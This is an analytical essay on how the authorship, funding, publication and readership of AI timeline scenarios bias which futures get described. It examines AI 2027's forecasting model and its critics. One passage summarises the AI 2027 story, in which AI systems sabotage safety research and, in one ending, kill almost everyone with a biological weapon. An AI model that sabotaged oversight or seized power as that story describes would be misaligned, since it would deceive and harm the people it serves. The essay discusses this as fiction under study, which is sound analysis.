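# Who writes AI timeline scenarios, and how that selects which futures get described

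## What the two charges say and how over-representation is measured

An AI scenario describes a course of future events in which artificial intelligence plays the main part, and which its author considers plausible but not necessarily the most likely. Some scenarios are long stories with dates, and others fill a page of a government report. Authors often publish several contrasting ones as a scenario set, so that a ministry or a company can ask how its plans would fare in each. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote such a set for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* describes four versions of the year 2030, in which AI progress has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated.

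Scenarios fall into four branches according to when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or something equivalent, arrives. It arrives within a few years of the time of writing in the short branch, in about a decade in the medium branch, and a good deal later in the long branch. In the plateau branch, progress stalls. AGI here means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, although definitions vary and the dates vary with them. The boundaries between branches are conventional, and the OECD classes fit them only roughly because those classes describe the state of AI in a fixed year, not the date AGI arrives.

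Critics accuse two communities in particular of describing the wrong mix of futures. The safety community consists of the researchers, writers, institutes and donors whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The other community works in foresight, the organised exploration of possible futures by governments, international bodies and firms to inform their planning.

### The two charges

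The charge against the safety community is that it writes too many short-branch scenarios, of which *AI 2027*, a dated story of AI systems automating AI research, is the best known. People who expect AGI soon have the most reason to worry about it, join the field and spend months on a scenario, while people who expect it in 2070 mostly work on other things. The collection can therefore lean early even if every author reports a sincere view. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, makes this case for predictions in general. It found that public statements put human-level AI earlier than survey answers did, by a very rough estimate of less than a decade at the median. An error of that size is modest when the predicted date is fifty years off, but large when the dispute is over whether AGI is three years away or ten.

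The charge against governments and consultancies is that they write too many futures in which little breaks with the past. An official who signs off a scenario has to defend it to colleagues, and a future that resembles the present is easier to defend. The resulting scenarios all sound reasonable but leave readers unprepared for a sharp break. Centre for Future Generations' *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* states that "business-as-usual" assumptions are still prevalent among many European policymakers. The Centre is a Brussels think tank whose stated purpose is to prepare decision-makers for rapid technological change, so it has a stake in this claim. The claim is also about what policymakers assume, which may differ from what their foresight units publish.

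### Four points at which selection acts

Both charges allege a selection effect, a distortion that arises because something related to the content has filtered what people see. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, gives a minimal model. In its model, some process picks a smaller collection of cases out of a larger one, and there is bias if the correlations in the two collections differ. The larger collection may be partly "virtual", since some selection processes prevent cases from ever existing.

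For scenarios, the larger collection is everything that a competent author could have written. The first selection happens when people become authors. AI Impacts points out that people are more likely to join a field if they are optimistic about its progress, so experts as a group may expect results early. A foresight unit recruits for other reasons and gets different people. Funding selects next, because a detailed scenario takes months of paid work, and the donor or department paying for it has a view on which futures deserve it.

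Publication is a further filter, and it does not always favour short timelines. AI Impacts observes that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not hold. This should make both very early and very late predictions more likely to be published. But publishers probably prefer more alarming claims, and nearer dangers are usually more alarming. The last filter is readership, since one scenario may reach millions of people and another only the committee that commissioned it. Attention weighting allows for this by counting each scenario according to the number of people it reaches.

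These points differ in the evidence they leave and the remedies they need. Authorship and funding act mostly before a scenario exists, so searching the published record won't show what they excluded. Readership leaves traces such as downloads and press coverage. If a donor pays for ten good long-branch scenarios and nobody reads them, the donor has corrected the funding but changed very little.

### The over-representation ratio

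A branch's over-representation is its share of published scenarios divided by its probability in a benchmark distribution. Someone has to supply this benchmark, which assigns a probability to each of the four branches. A ratio of 1 means the branch's share of scenarios equals its probability, and a ratio of 2 means its share is twice its probability.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the benchmark gives the short, medium, long and plateau branches probabilities of 20, 30, 30 and 20 per cent, and that authors write scenarios at relative rates of 4:2:1:1 per percentage point of probability. Multiplying probability by rate gives 80, 60, 30 and 20, so the short branch accounts for 80 out of 190, or about 42 per cent, of the scenarios. Suppose also that the average short-branch scenario reaches five times as many readers as a long-branch or plateau one, and the average medium-branch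 scenario twice as many. The figures then become 400, 120, 30 and 20, and the short branch accounts for 400 out of 570, or about 70 per cent, of the total readership.

| Branch (invented figures) | Benchmark probability | Published share | Ratio | Attention share | Ratio by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20% | 42% | 2.1 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 30% | 32% | 1.05 | 21% | 0.7 |
| Long | 30% | 16% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 |
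| Plateau | 20% | 11% | 0.5 | 4% | 0.2 |

(The published shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The effects of the filters multiply. A doubling at authorship and another at funding are enough to produce a writing rate of 4. If the short branch also has a fivefold advantage in readers, it gets twenty times as much attention as the long branch for each point of probability. The medium branch is slightly over-represented when measured by documents but clearly under-represented when measured by readers, even though the number of medium-branch scenarios hasn't changed.

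Published scenarios are hard to count because predictions that AI will arrive late can go unrecorded. AI Impacts describes a dataset of predictions that included a bet between the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The dataset listed Kurzweil's "yes" as a prediction and left out Kapor's "no". Other omissions are subtler and unavoidable. If ten people write books about the year 2050, those who expect human-level AI before then will mention it, and those who expect it later may have no reason to. Scenarios have much the same problem. A pensions forecast for 2045 that assumes ordinary growth in effect predicts the long or plateau branch, but no catalogue of AI scenarios will list it.

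Every catalogue also has its own biases. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 scenario studies, all in English and from the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, and acknowledges that it inherits any biases in that library. A similar search would miss most of the safety community's output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, found that the literature on forecasting AGI is mostly on blogs, forums and prediction platforms rather than in indexed journals.

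### Which benchmark

Neither charge means anything without a benchmark, because "too many short-timeline scenarios" has to mean too many compared with something. If 42 per cent of scenarios fall in the short branch, that is about double the right share for someone who gives the branch a 20 per cent chance, but too small a share for someone who gives it 60 per cent. Three benchmarks are plausible, and they give different answers.

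Surveys of AI researchers are the obvious candidate for a baseline. AI Impacts argues that they suffer less from publication bias than public statements do, because answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and most people decide whether to take part before they see the questions. But survey results depend on wording. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey the median researcher gave even odds of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, which makes a set of scenarios dated before 2030 look badly lopsided. The same survey put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later, because the question was worded differently. The Metaculus forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, on criteria that are easier to meet. A median of 2047 is also compatible with either a 5 or a 25 per cent chance of AGI before 2030, and the over-representation ratio for short-timeline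 scenarios would differ fivefold between the two.

The tendency of optimists to join the field affects survey answers as well as books. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics objected to AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement closely involved in AI safety, and to the low number of respondents in its earlier surveys. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that beliefs within the group are "more all over the place than people think", and her team tried to raise the number of respondents. Still, the surveys usually used to judge the safety community are run by people whom critics consider part of it.

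The authors' own beliefs are a very different benchmark. Sarma and colleagues call people "scaling maximalists" if they expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, mainly from applying more computing power to current methods. If such people write mostly short-branch scenarios, their scenarios are in proportion to their beliefs. By this measure, almost no sincere author over-represents short branches, but an author does if they privately expect AGI in 2038 and publish a story set in 2028 because more people will read it.

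Many foresight teams use equal weights in practice, even if they wouldn't describe it that way. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and give each of their four classes one main scenario and two variants, so no class is over-represented by this standard. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines two uncertainties, the advance of AI and the readiness of workers, to get four scenarios, so half of them have faster AI progress regardless of how likely that is. Equal weights also depend on how the classes are drawn. Splitting the long branch in two, for example, lowers every other branch's fair share from 25 per cent to 20.

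Whether the invented 42 per cent share counts as over-representation depends on the benchmark. The ratio is 4.2 against a survey that gives the short branch 10 per cent, 1.7 against equal weights, and 0.9 against authors who give the branch 45 per cent. One way to handle this is to put a range on the benchmark, as engineers do when they test self-driving cars. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares 1,600 synthetic driving scenarios with an estimate of real driving conditions that uses intervals instead of single numbers. If the short branch's probability lies between 10 and 40 per cent, a 42 per cent share is over-represented by a factor of between 1.05 and 4.2, so the charge holds, though perhaps only just. If the range extends to 50 per cent, the charge is no longer established.

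### Two meanings of continuity

The charge against governments is also ambiguous, because "continuity" can mean two things. Social continuity is a future in which the economy and institutions change no faster than they did under past technologies. Trend continuity is a future in which AI capabilities keep improving at their recent rate. Trend continuity can lead to a future that is far from business as usual. In the OECD class where progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can perform many professional tasks that would take a person a month. In the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), continued progress already means AI that matches most humans at most cognitive tasks.

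Technical progress and social or economic change can also occur separately. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* holds that even widespread use of existing AI would change the nature of work, so social disruption does not depend on further technical progress. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who can accept rapid technical progress and still expect economic transformation only in the 2040s or later. They separate the two because productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories adopted electricity.

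A critic of government foresight therefore has to say whether the complaint is too much social continuity or too much trend continuity, meaning too little attention to take-off (a sharp acceleration of AI progress, usually because AI automates AI research). A set of scenarios in which AI progress continues and many people lose their jobs is evidence against the first complaint but may be evidence for the second. The two complaints also need different benchmarks, with probabilities for social change for the first and probabilities for AI capabilities for the second.

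### Scenarios written to test plans

A scenario set does not have to reflect how likely each future is. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers its scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, not as predictions. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and look for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and under-prepared for. On this view, an unlikely short-branch scenario can be worth including because it would leave the least time to react. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which came out of a one-day exercise the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in 2025, accordingly urges governments to address the most challenging scenarios immediately.

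The self-driving car engineers do this openly. They give bad weather 1.4 times its ordinary weight, urban roads 1.3 times and night driving 1.25 times, because a test suite full of sunny motorways would find few faults. They state the multipliers, so readers can calculate the real frequencies. Readers of a scenario set without probabilities can't do this, and some will treat the number of scenarios describing an outcome as a measure of how likely it is.

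Climate research has already had this argument. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, reported that a sizeable portion of recent climate impact studies had focused on a single high-emissions scenario, which people often called "business as usual". Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, considered that scenario unrealistic. They complained in part that researchers had treated it as the most likely future without climate policy, and they traced the misuse partly to users in different disciplines who wanted different things from the same scenarios.

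## The case that safety-community scenarios lean towards short timelines

Critics who think the safety community's scenarios lean towards short timelines point to several mechanisms, from who enters the field to how a modeller picks a curve. Only self-selection and publication bias have numerical estimates, which AI Impacts published in two analyses in 2015. Both analyses cover dates that people predicted in public or in surveys, not scenarios.

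### Self-selection into the field

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* uses a simple model in which a person's predicted date for human-level AI depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on things that have little to do with it, such as their general optimism and how they read the history of technology. If optimists are more likely to go into AI research, AI researchers will give earlier dates than an equally well-informed group picked at random. The same selection happens within the field when researchers who think human-level AI is close choose to work on AGI. Joining the safety community may also select for people who expect it soon, but AI Impacts did not study that group.

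AI Impacts looked for the effect in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions about AI. The dataset is named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned and paid for the work. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the statements, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala sorted the results. Armstrong says in *AI timeline prediction data* that he read extracts to decide whether a phrase like "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. He used only dates that people had predicted, or the midpoints of their ranges. He also included his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he classed as non-expert.

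AI Impacts edited this collection and converted each statement into roughly the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. The statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from other people. The median date from AGI researchers was about two decades earlier than the median from other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* puts the gap at about five years between the most optimistic members of these two groups and at least about sixty years between the least optimistic. So the AGI researchers differed mainly in giving few very late dates, as one would expect if people who think human-level AI is that far off don't go into AGI research. But the groups are so small that the late end of each range depends on one or two individuals. The statements also span at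 least 12 years, so some of the difference could come from when people spoke.

AI Impacts treats the two-decade gap as a rough upper limit on the bias, because it could think of several reasons why AGI researchers' predictions would be too early and few why they would be too late. It attributes most of the bias to the AGI researchers because they are the smaller group. Suppose 10 researchers out of 100 move into AGI, and that they expect human-level AI in 2035 on average while the other 90 expect it in 2055. The average for all 100 is 2053, which is 18 years later than the AGI researchers' average but only 2 years earlier than the other researchers' average.

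AI Impacts admits that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. People who work on AGI may know more about how close it is. The gap could also come from wishful thinking or from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. If people's predictions were influenced by a wish to live to see AGI, older people should predict that it will come sooner. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the predicted time to AI, which is practically zero.

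*How we're predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2015) instead found that, across 95 predictions, experts contradicted each other considerably and their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. This weakens the case that early dates come from superior knowledge. It also fits poorly with the selection argument, which implies that AI researchers should be more optimistic than outsiders. In its edited version, AI Impacts does find that AI researchers predict AI at least a decade earlier than "others", but six people are too few to settle the matter.

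A concentration of optimists in one field skews predictions overall only if that field is overrepresented among the people making them, and AI Impacts found that it was. Of the surveys it had recorded, 80 per cent targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. It concluded that predictions as a whole were probably decades too early. The imbalance could easily be larger among scenarios, because writing one takes far more effort than answering a survey, but AI Impacts did not count scenarios.

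If self-selection explains the gap, people who later join the field should already give earlier dates before they have learnt much about it. If knowledge explains it, they should start with the same views as everyone else and shift to earlier dates as they learn. A study could test this by asking students for their dates and following them through their careers. The MIRI dataset can't separate the two explanations, because it sorts people by the work they already do. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues later tested for bias in who answered their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*), but that kind of bias arises after people have chosen their field.

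### Why early predictions enter the record

AI Impacts' companion analysis gives five reasons why people publish and record early predictions more often than late ones. Two are that people prefer to state unusual views and that nearer dangers cause more alarm. As an example of the first, AI Impacts notes that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people think.

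Two further reasons concern the "no" answers that collectors miss. Besides the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, the MIRI dataset included several 70-year estimates from a group who had apparently been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later, or never. The collectors recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction and ignored the other answers. If the question had been about 40 years, the same beliefs would have appeared as a cluster of 40-year predictions. Collectors can correct an error like this, and AI Impacts tried to, but they can't recover predictions that authors leave unstated. The fifth reason is again self-selection, since experts are better placed than outsiders to make credible predictions about their field.

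AI Impacts' estimate of less than a decade came from comparing public statements with surveys. In the discussion notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace described comparing similar groups, such as surveys of AI researchers with statements by AI researchers. The dates predicted in the surveys were between 0 and 23 years later than those in the statements. She called her assessment very cursory. Because both sides come from the same profession, any optimism that led people into it affects both and largely cancels out. The estimate therefore measures a different effect from the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and both effects could bias an AGI researcher's public statement.

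The effect of this correction on recent scenarios depends heavily on whether it is a fixed number of years or a fraction of the wait. Suppose that public statements put human-level AI 25 years away and surveys put it 32 years away. Publication might make dates seven years too early, in which case a story set three years from now should be set ten years from now. Or it might shorten the wait by about a fifth, in which case the three years should be just under four. The 2015 comparison doesn't show which is right, because most of the predictions in it were decades ahead.

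Publication bias could also affect scenarios more than statements. AI Impacts argues that only people with a strong interest in a message will write a book to promote it, and a dated scenario with research appendices is closer to a book than to a survey answer. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by privately asking many forecasters for their dates and then seeing which of them go on to write scenarios. If publication bias is at work, the forecasters who write scenarios should have earlier dates than those who write nothing.

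### Pressure to agree

Some critics go further and argue that incentives and social norms sustain short timelines whatever the technical evidence. This argument caused a long dispute inside the community in 2019, when 73 per cent of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years. The critics point first to money, since a project that promises results soon looks more valuable than one that doesn't. The neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was ten years away, and the European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, which did not deliver one. Japan's government spent hundreds of millions of dollars from 1982 on its Fifth Generation computers, an AI project that also fell far short of its promises. The critics also point to fear of rivals. If somebody else is about to build AGI carelessly, careful people can argue that they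 need resources to build it first, and that argument is weaker if AGI is fifty years away.

The way a field treats its critics could keep belief in short timelines going. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that current methods can't reason properly, was told to stop criticising unless he had a practical alternative. If everyone followed this rule, people would listen only to objections that described another route to AGI, and a critic could not simply say that nobody knows how to build it yet.

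The argument about secrecy fits the safety community best. Some people with short timelines won't give their reasons in full, because explaining which techniques might combine to produce AGI could help someone to build it. The motive is reasonable, but outsiders then see a date without the argument for it, so they can't rebut that argument. As a compromise, one participant in the 2019 dispute suggested that forecasters could publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their view rests on arguments they are withholding.

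The best reply was that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. In 2019, prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio said publicly that AGI was far away. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding thought hype would ruin the field's credibility again, and long timelines were the respectable, sceptical view. On this account, researchers faced pressure not to predict short timelines, at least in universities. Other people pointed out that Marcus's opponents mostly hadn't been defending early AGI. They thought he was attacking a position that nobody serious held.

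Defenders of the original argument answered that one can describe the pressures towards short timelines without cataloguing the opposing ones, which may not be equally strong. That is true, but it shows only that some pressure exists. Whether a whole community's scenarios lean early depends on the net effect of all the pressures, which nobody in the dispute had worked out. Later commenters observed that the people accused of deluding themselves in 2019 looked a good deal more accurate five or six years on. This is embarrassing for the critics, although the people they accused could have reached a correct belief for bad reasons.

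If social pressure matters, we would expect people to give later dates for AGI in private than under their own names, and to go quiet or leave if they come to think AGI is further off. In 2019, one of the critics' opponents proposed asking researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would detect pressure towards either shorter or longer timelines. No one appears to have done this.

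### Hiring, deference and counting the same opinion twice

An organisation can produce agreement more directly by hiring people who already agree. Members of the community argued about this in 2025, after former employees of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts AI progress, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. People who think AGI is near and dangerous saw this as using a safety-minded institute to speed up AI. Some wanted Epoch to hire more carefully. The objection was that if a forecasting institute employs only people who believe in short timelines and high risk, its forecasts will repeat the beliefs it hired for.

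One suggested solution was to hire people with a range of views about dates but require them to follow shared rules of conduct, such as not leaving to found a company that accelerates AI. This is difficult because views about dates and conduct are correlated. A person who expects AGI in 35 years will see less harm in a company that automates office work, and is less likely to take a job that rules out founding one. The rule can therefore filter out people with long timelines even though it doesn't mention timelines. It won't filter out everyone who expects AGI late, since some of them still think it dangerous enough to warrant caution.

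The filter was not fully effective at Epoch, which had employed a Mechanize founder who puts AGI 30 to 40 years away. A proper test would compare the dates given by hired and rejected applicants at safety organisations, and by staff who left and staff who stayed. These organisations may already have the records to do this, but none appears to have published the result.

Deference causes a related problem. If twenty people give similar dates, they look like twenty pieces of evidence, but some may have taken their date from others on the list. By a standard statistical formula, n opinions with a correlation of r between every pair carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twenty opinions with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 20 / 10.5, or about two, independent ones. Deference doesn't make dates earlier by itself, since people could just as well defer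 to a sceptic, but it makes the views of a few respected people look like a consensus, whichever way those people lean.

A disagreement over a career guide from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers, shows how this can happen. The guide stated that many experts "now" thought current methods could lead to transformative AI. A reader asked what evidence there was that the number was rising. The guide's author replied that the surveys went back only to 2016 and could not show the change by themselves, so he had relied partly on conversations with people in the field. He added that he did worry about selection for short timelines in the community. If someone reads such a guide, enters the field and repeats the claim, the next author may hear it from them in the same kind of conversation.

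The same thing can happen to a researcher who is trying to be neutral. In 2024 an analyst at an AI safety think tank collected predictions of when AI would transform society. She listed well-known people, looked for dates they had given, and noticed that the list leaned heavily one way. As a newcomer, she suspected that she had heard first of the people most worried about AI in the near future. To balance the list, she looked for sceptics and added the economist Robin Hanson, partly because he had put rough numbers on his view, which many sceptics do not. Her correction was sensible, but she made it by judgement, so we don't know how large the skew was. Two people could measure it by separately drawing up lists, one from the names that newcomers hear and the other at random from published AI researchers, and asking everyone on both for a date.

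### Modelling choices in *AI 2027*

AI Impacts' argument about self-selection applies to predictions that rest on personal judgement, not to explicit procedures that other people can check for bias. A forecaster might therefore hope that a quantitative model would keep their own expectations from biasing the forecast. The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 is a good case to examine because a computational physicist who writes as titotal publicly criticised it in detail. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* answered him in December 2025.

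Their model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks. The length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes skilled people and known as its time horizon, had been doubling every few months. The forecasters gave 45 per cent weight to the possibility that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

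This curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a date that doesn't depend on the length of task AI can do today. If the present doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings takes t + td + td² + …, which equals t / (1 − d). With t at 5 months and d at 0.9, that is 50 months, or just over four years. Systems that could manage only a few nanoseconds of human work would get there on the same day as systems that could manage 15 minutes. Choosing this curve therefore largely determines the date, and titotal argued that neither the data nor the stated reasons justified using it.

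The *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes that the authors' thinking on this point was underdeveloped when they published, but it defends the shape of the curve. An AI that was better than people at every coding task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If AI is ever to reach that level with finite computing power and research, its time horizon must at some stage grow faster than any steady doubling allows. The authors also think that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task carries over to others. They answer the objection about nanoseconds by saying that a system with a much shorter horizon would also be at a slower stage of the curve, so t should be longer too. They would now give the accelerating curve a probability of more than 45 per cent.

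These are serious arguments that growth will accelerate eventually, but they are much weaker evidence about when the acceleration starts or how strong it is. Small differences matter. A revision planned later would raise d from 0.9 to 0.92, which in the simple formula moves the infinite horizon from 50 months to 62.5.

Eli Lifland, one of the authors, ran a small check of the kind that could show whether expectations shaped the design. He estimated how hard successive doublings would be before working out what his estimates implied for the curve. They implied that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He tried other formulas but kept the original because none was both comparably simple and a better fit. His estimates were one person's intuition, and he did not regard them as strong evidence, but outsiders could repeat the exercise with people who don't know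 which answer the modellers prefer.

titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied AI had made research slower in the past than it would have been without AI. The authors traced this to a bug, and fixing it moved their median date nine months later. Once they had dealt with all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and made a few improvements of their own, the median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

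People tend to check a surprising result harder than one they expected. If modellers who expect AGI soon behave this way, the errors that survive until publication should mostly make dates too early, and corrections should mostly move them later. The corrections to *AI 2027* fit this, with a net shift of 27 months. But the authors' response gives a counterexample. Tom Davidson's earlier model, which inspired many of their choices, had errors in some key quantities, and fixing them moved its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. A count of corrections across all published timeline models would be a fairer test than either case, but nobody appears to have made one.

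The team first set AGI in 2027 because that was the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members. It then worked on the story and the model in parallel, so the date did not come from the finished model. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* records the team's explanation that it was too late to rewrite everything to happen a year later. The team disclosed in the scenario's first footnote that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's date, which was roughly their mode, the single most likely date. Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail of late dates, which pulls the median later than the mode. Authors who set their stories at the mode will therefore publish dates earlier than their own medians, even if they aren't trying to make AGI look closer than they think it is.

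## The defence of short-timeline scenarios

People who write short-timeline scenarios mostly defend them as descriptions of the future they expect. *AI 2027* is the best test of this defence because two of its authors have published timeline forecasts going back years. Others say that a scenario should explore the future the world is least prepared for, whether or not it is likely, or point out that the safety community has begun to publish slower scenarios too.

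### What *AI 2027* describes

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he did so to write the promised sequel to a scenario he had posted in 2021. The sequel, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out on 3 April 2025. He wrote it with forecaster Eli Lifland, former AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen and Harvard student Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess at what the impact of superhuman AI might look like, and gives predictive accuracy as its goal.

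The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. By early 2026, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is using AI to make software progress one and a half times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027, AI has almost fully automated coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model. Over the rest of the year, each generation of AI systems builds a better one, and by December they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, there are signs inside the company that the systems are sabotaging safety research. Someone resigns and leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down.

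In one ending the company carries on. Robots build factories that build more robots through 2028 and 2029, people hand over more and more decisions, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending the company uses a lead of a few months to switch to a safer method of development, which works. Lifland said in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team wrote two endings partly because one might have made them look more confident than they were. They had also tried to write a longer and more robust slowdown, but couldn't make the geopolitics realistic. The second ending protects readers from over-confidence about the outcome but not about the timing, because superhuman AI arrives at about the same time in both.

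The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in each of AI governance and technical work. Kokotajlo has said that Gary Marcus, who doesn't believe in short timelines, read a draft and liked it.

This was a lot of scrutiny, but most of it went to the story. The team estimated that the timelines model got about 5 per cent as much effort, and almost none of the people who received it with the later drafts seem to have looked at it. None of the reviewers raised the problems that titotal later found. The review is therefore decent evidence that informed readers found the course of events plausible, but much weaker evidence that those events would happen in 2027. After publication, a climate scientist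 suggested printing comments from outside experts alongside scenarios like this one, so that readers could see where the experts disagreed. Kokotajlo said the team might do some version of that in future.

### The authors' own dates

One way to test whether a scenario's author is sincere is to compare the scenario's date with what the author predicted before having a scenario to promote. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* makes this comparison possible for Kokotajlo and Lifland. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though some older forecasts used looser definitions.

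| Median date for AGI | January 2024 (first draft begun) | April 2025 (publication) | July–August 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | End of 2029 | 2030 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | 2033 | 2035 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo passes the test easily. His median forecast for AGI fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in late 2020, and then to 2027 in December 2022, over a year before work on the scenario began. In February 2024 he wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because that was about when the chance of AGI would reach 50 per cent. He moved his median to 2028 two months before publication.

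In a footnote, the team gave 2027 as roughly its most likely year. Lifland says, a little more loosely, that basically everyone on the team thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, or close to it.

The later revisions also suggest that the team was sincere, since it would have had little reason to publicise a delay if it only wanted to alarm people. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had since shortened, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they can't be compared directly with forecasts that allow for government intervention.

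Lifland's record fits the defence less well. In 2021 his median was 2060, and he was deliberately discounting short timelines because he thought people who held them were more likely to end up in AI safety. He moved to 2050 the next year, after AI did better than he had forecast on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By mid-2024 he was at 2035. He has forgotten exactly why, but thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending time around people with shorter timelines. The team's model then gave earlier dates than he expected, which helped to move him to 2031 by publication. Three months later, corrections to the model helped to move him back to 2033.

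None of this suggests that Lifland was insincere, but his belief came partly from the people around him and partly from a model with errors in it. Sincerity rules out deliberate exaggeration, but self-selection and deference affect sincere people too.

### How the most likely year can precede the median

A forecaster whose median estimate for AGI is 2031 can honestly call 2027 the most likely year. The figures below are invented, but they have the same shape as most AGI forecasts.

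| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 13% | 19% |
| 2028 | 11% | 30% |
| 2029 | 9% | 39% |
| 2030 | 8% | 47% |
| 2031 | 7% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 16% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 84% |
| After 2045 or never | 16% | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027 for the arrival of AGI, but there is an 81 per cent chance that it arrives later. The median is 2031, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. The median is later than 2027 because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. One reason for the tail, given in an exchange on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the late cases over a longer period.

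Real forecasts of AGI tend to peak before their median year. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* cites distributions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, which both peaked in 2027 or at its very end and had medians in 2031. Kokotajlo's own distribution in early 2026 peaked in 2028, although he gave only a 27 per cent chance of AGI arriving by then. His 80 per cent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

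Writing a story step by step moves the date earlier for a related reason. Suppose a project has six stages, each with a 75 per cent chance of taking one month and a 25 per cent chance of taking three. Someone who always picks the most likely next step describes a project that takes six months. But the project takes nine months on average, and the chance that no stage runs late is only 18 per cent.

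Lifland has noticed that the same method leaves out strange events. If something very strange has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always chooses the most likely events for each month will never include it. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63 per cent. He thinks that *AI 2027* probably should have included more of them. Some might have sped up AI, but a war over Taiwan or a financial crash would probably have slowed it.

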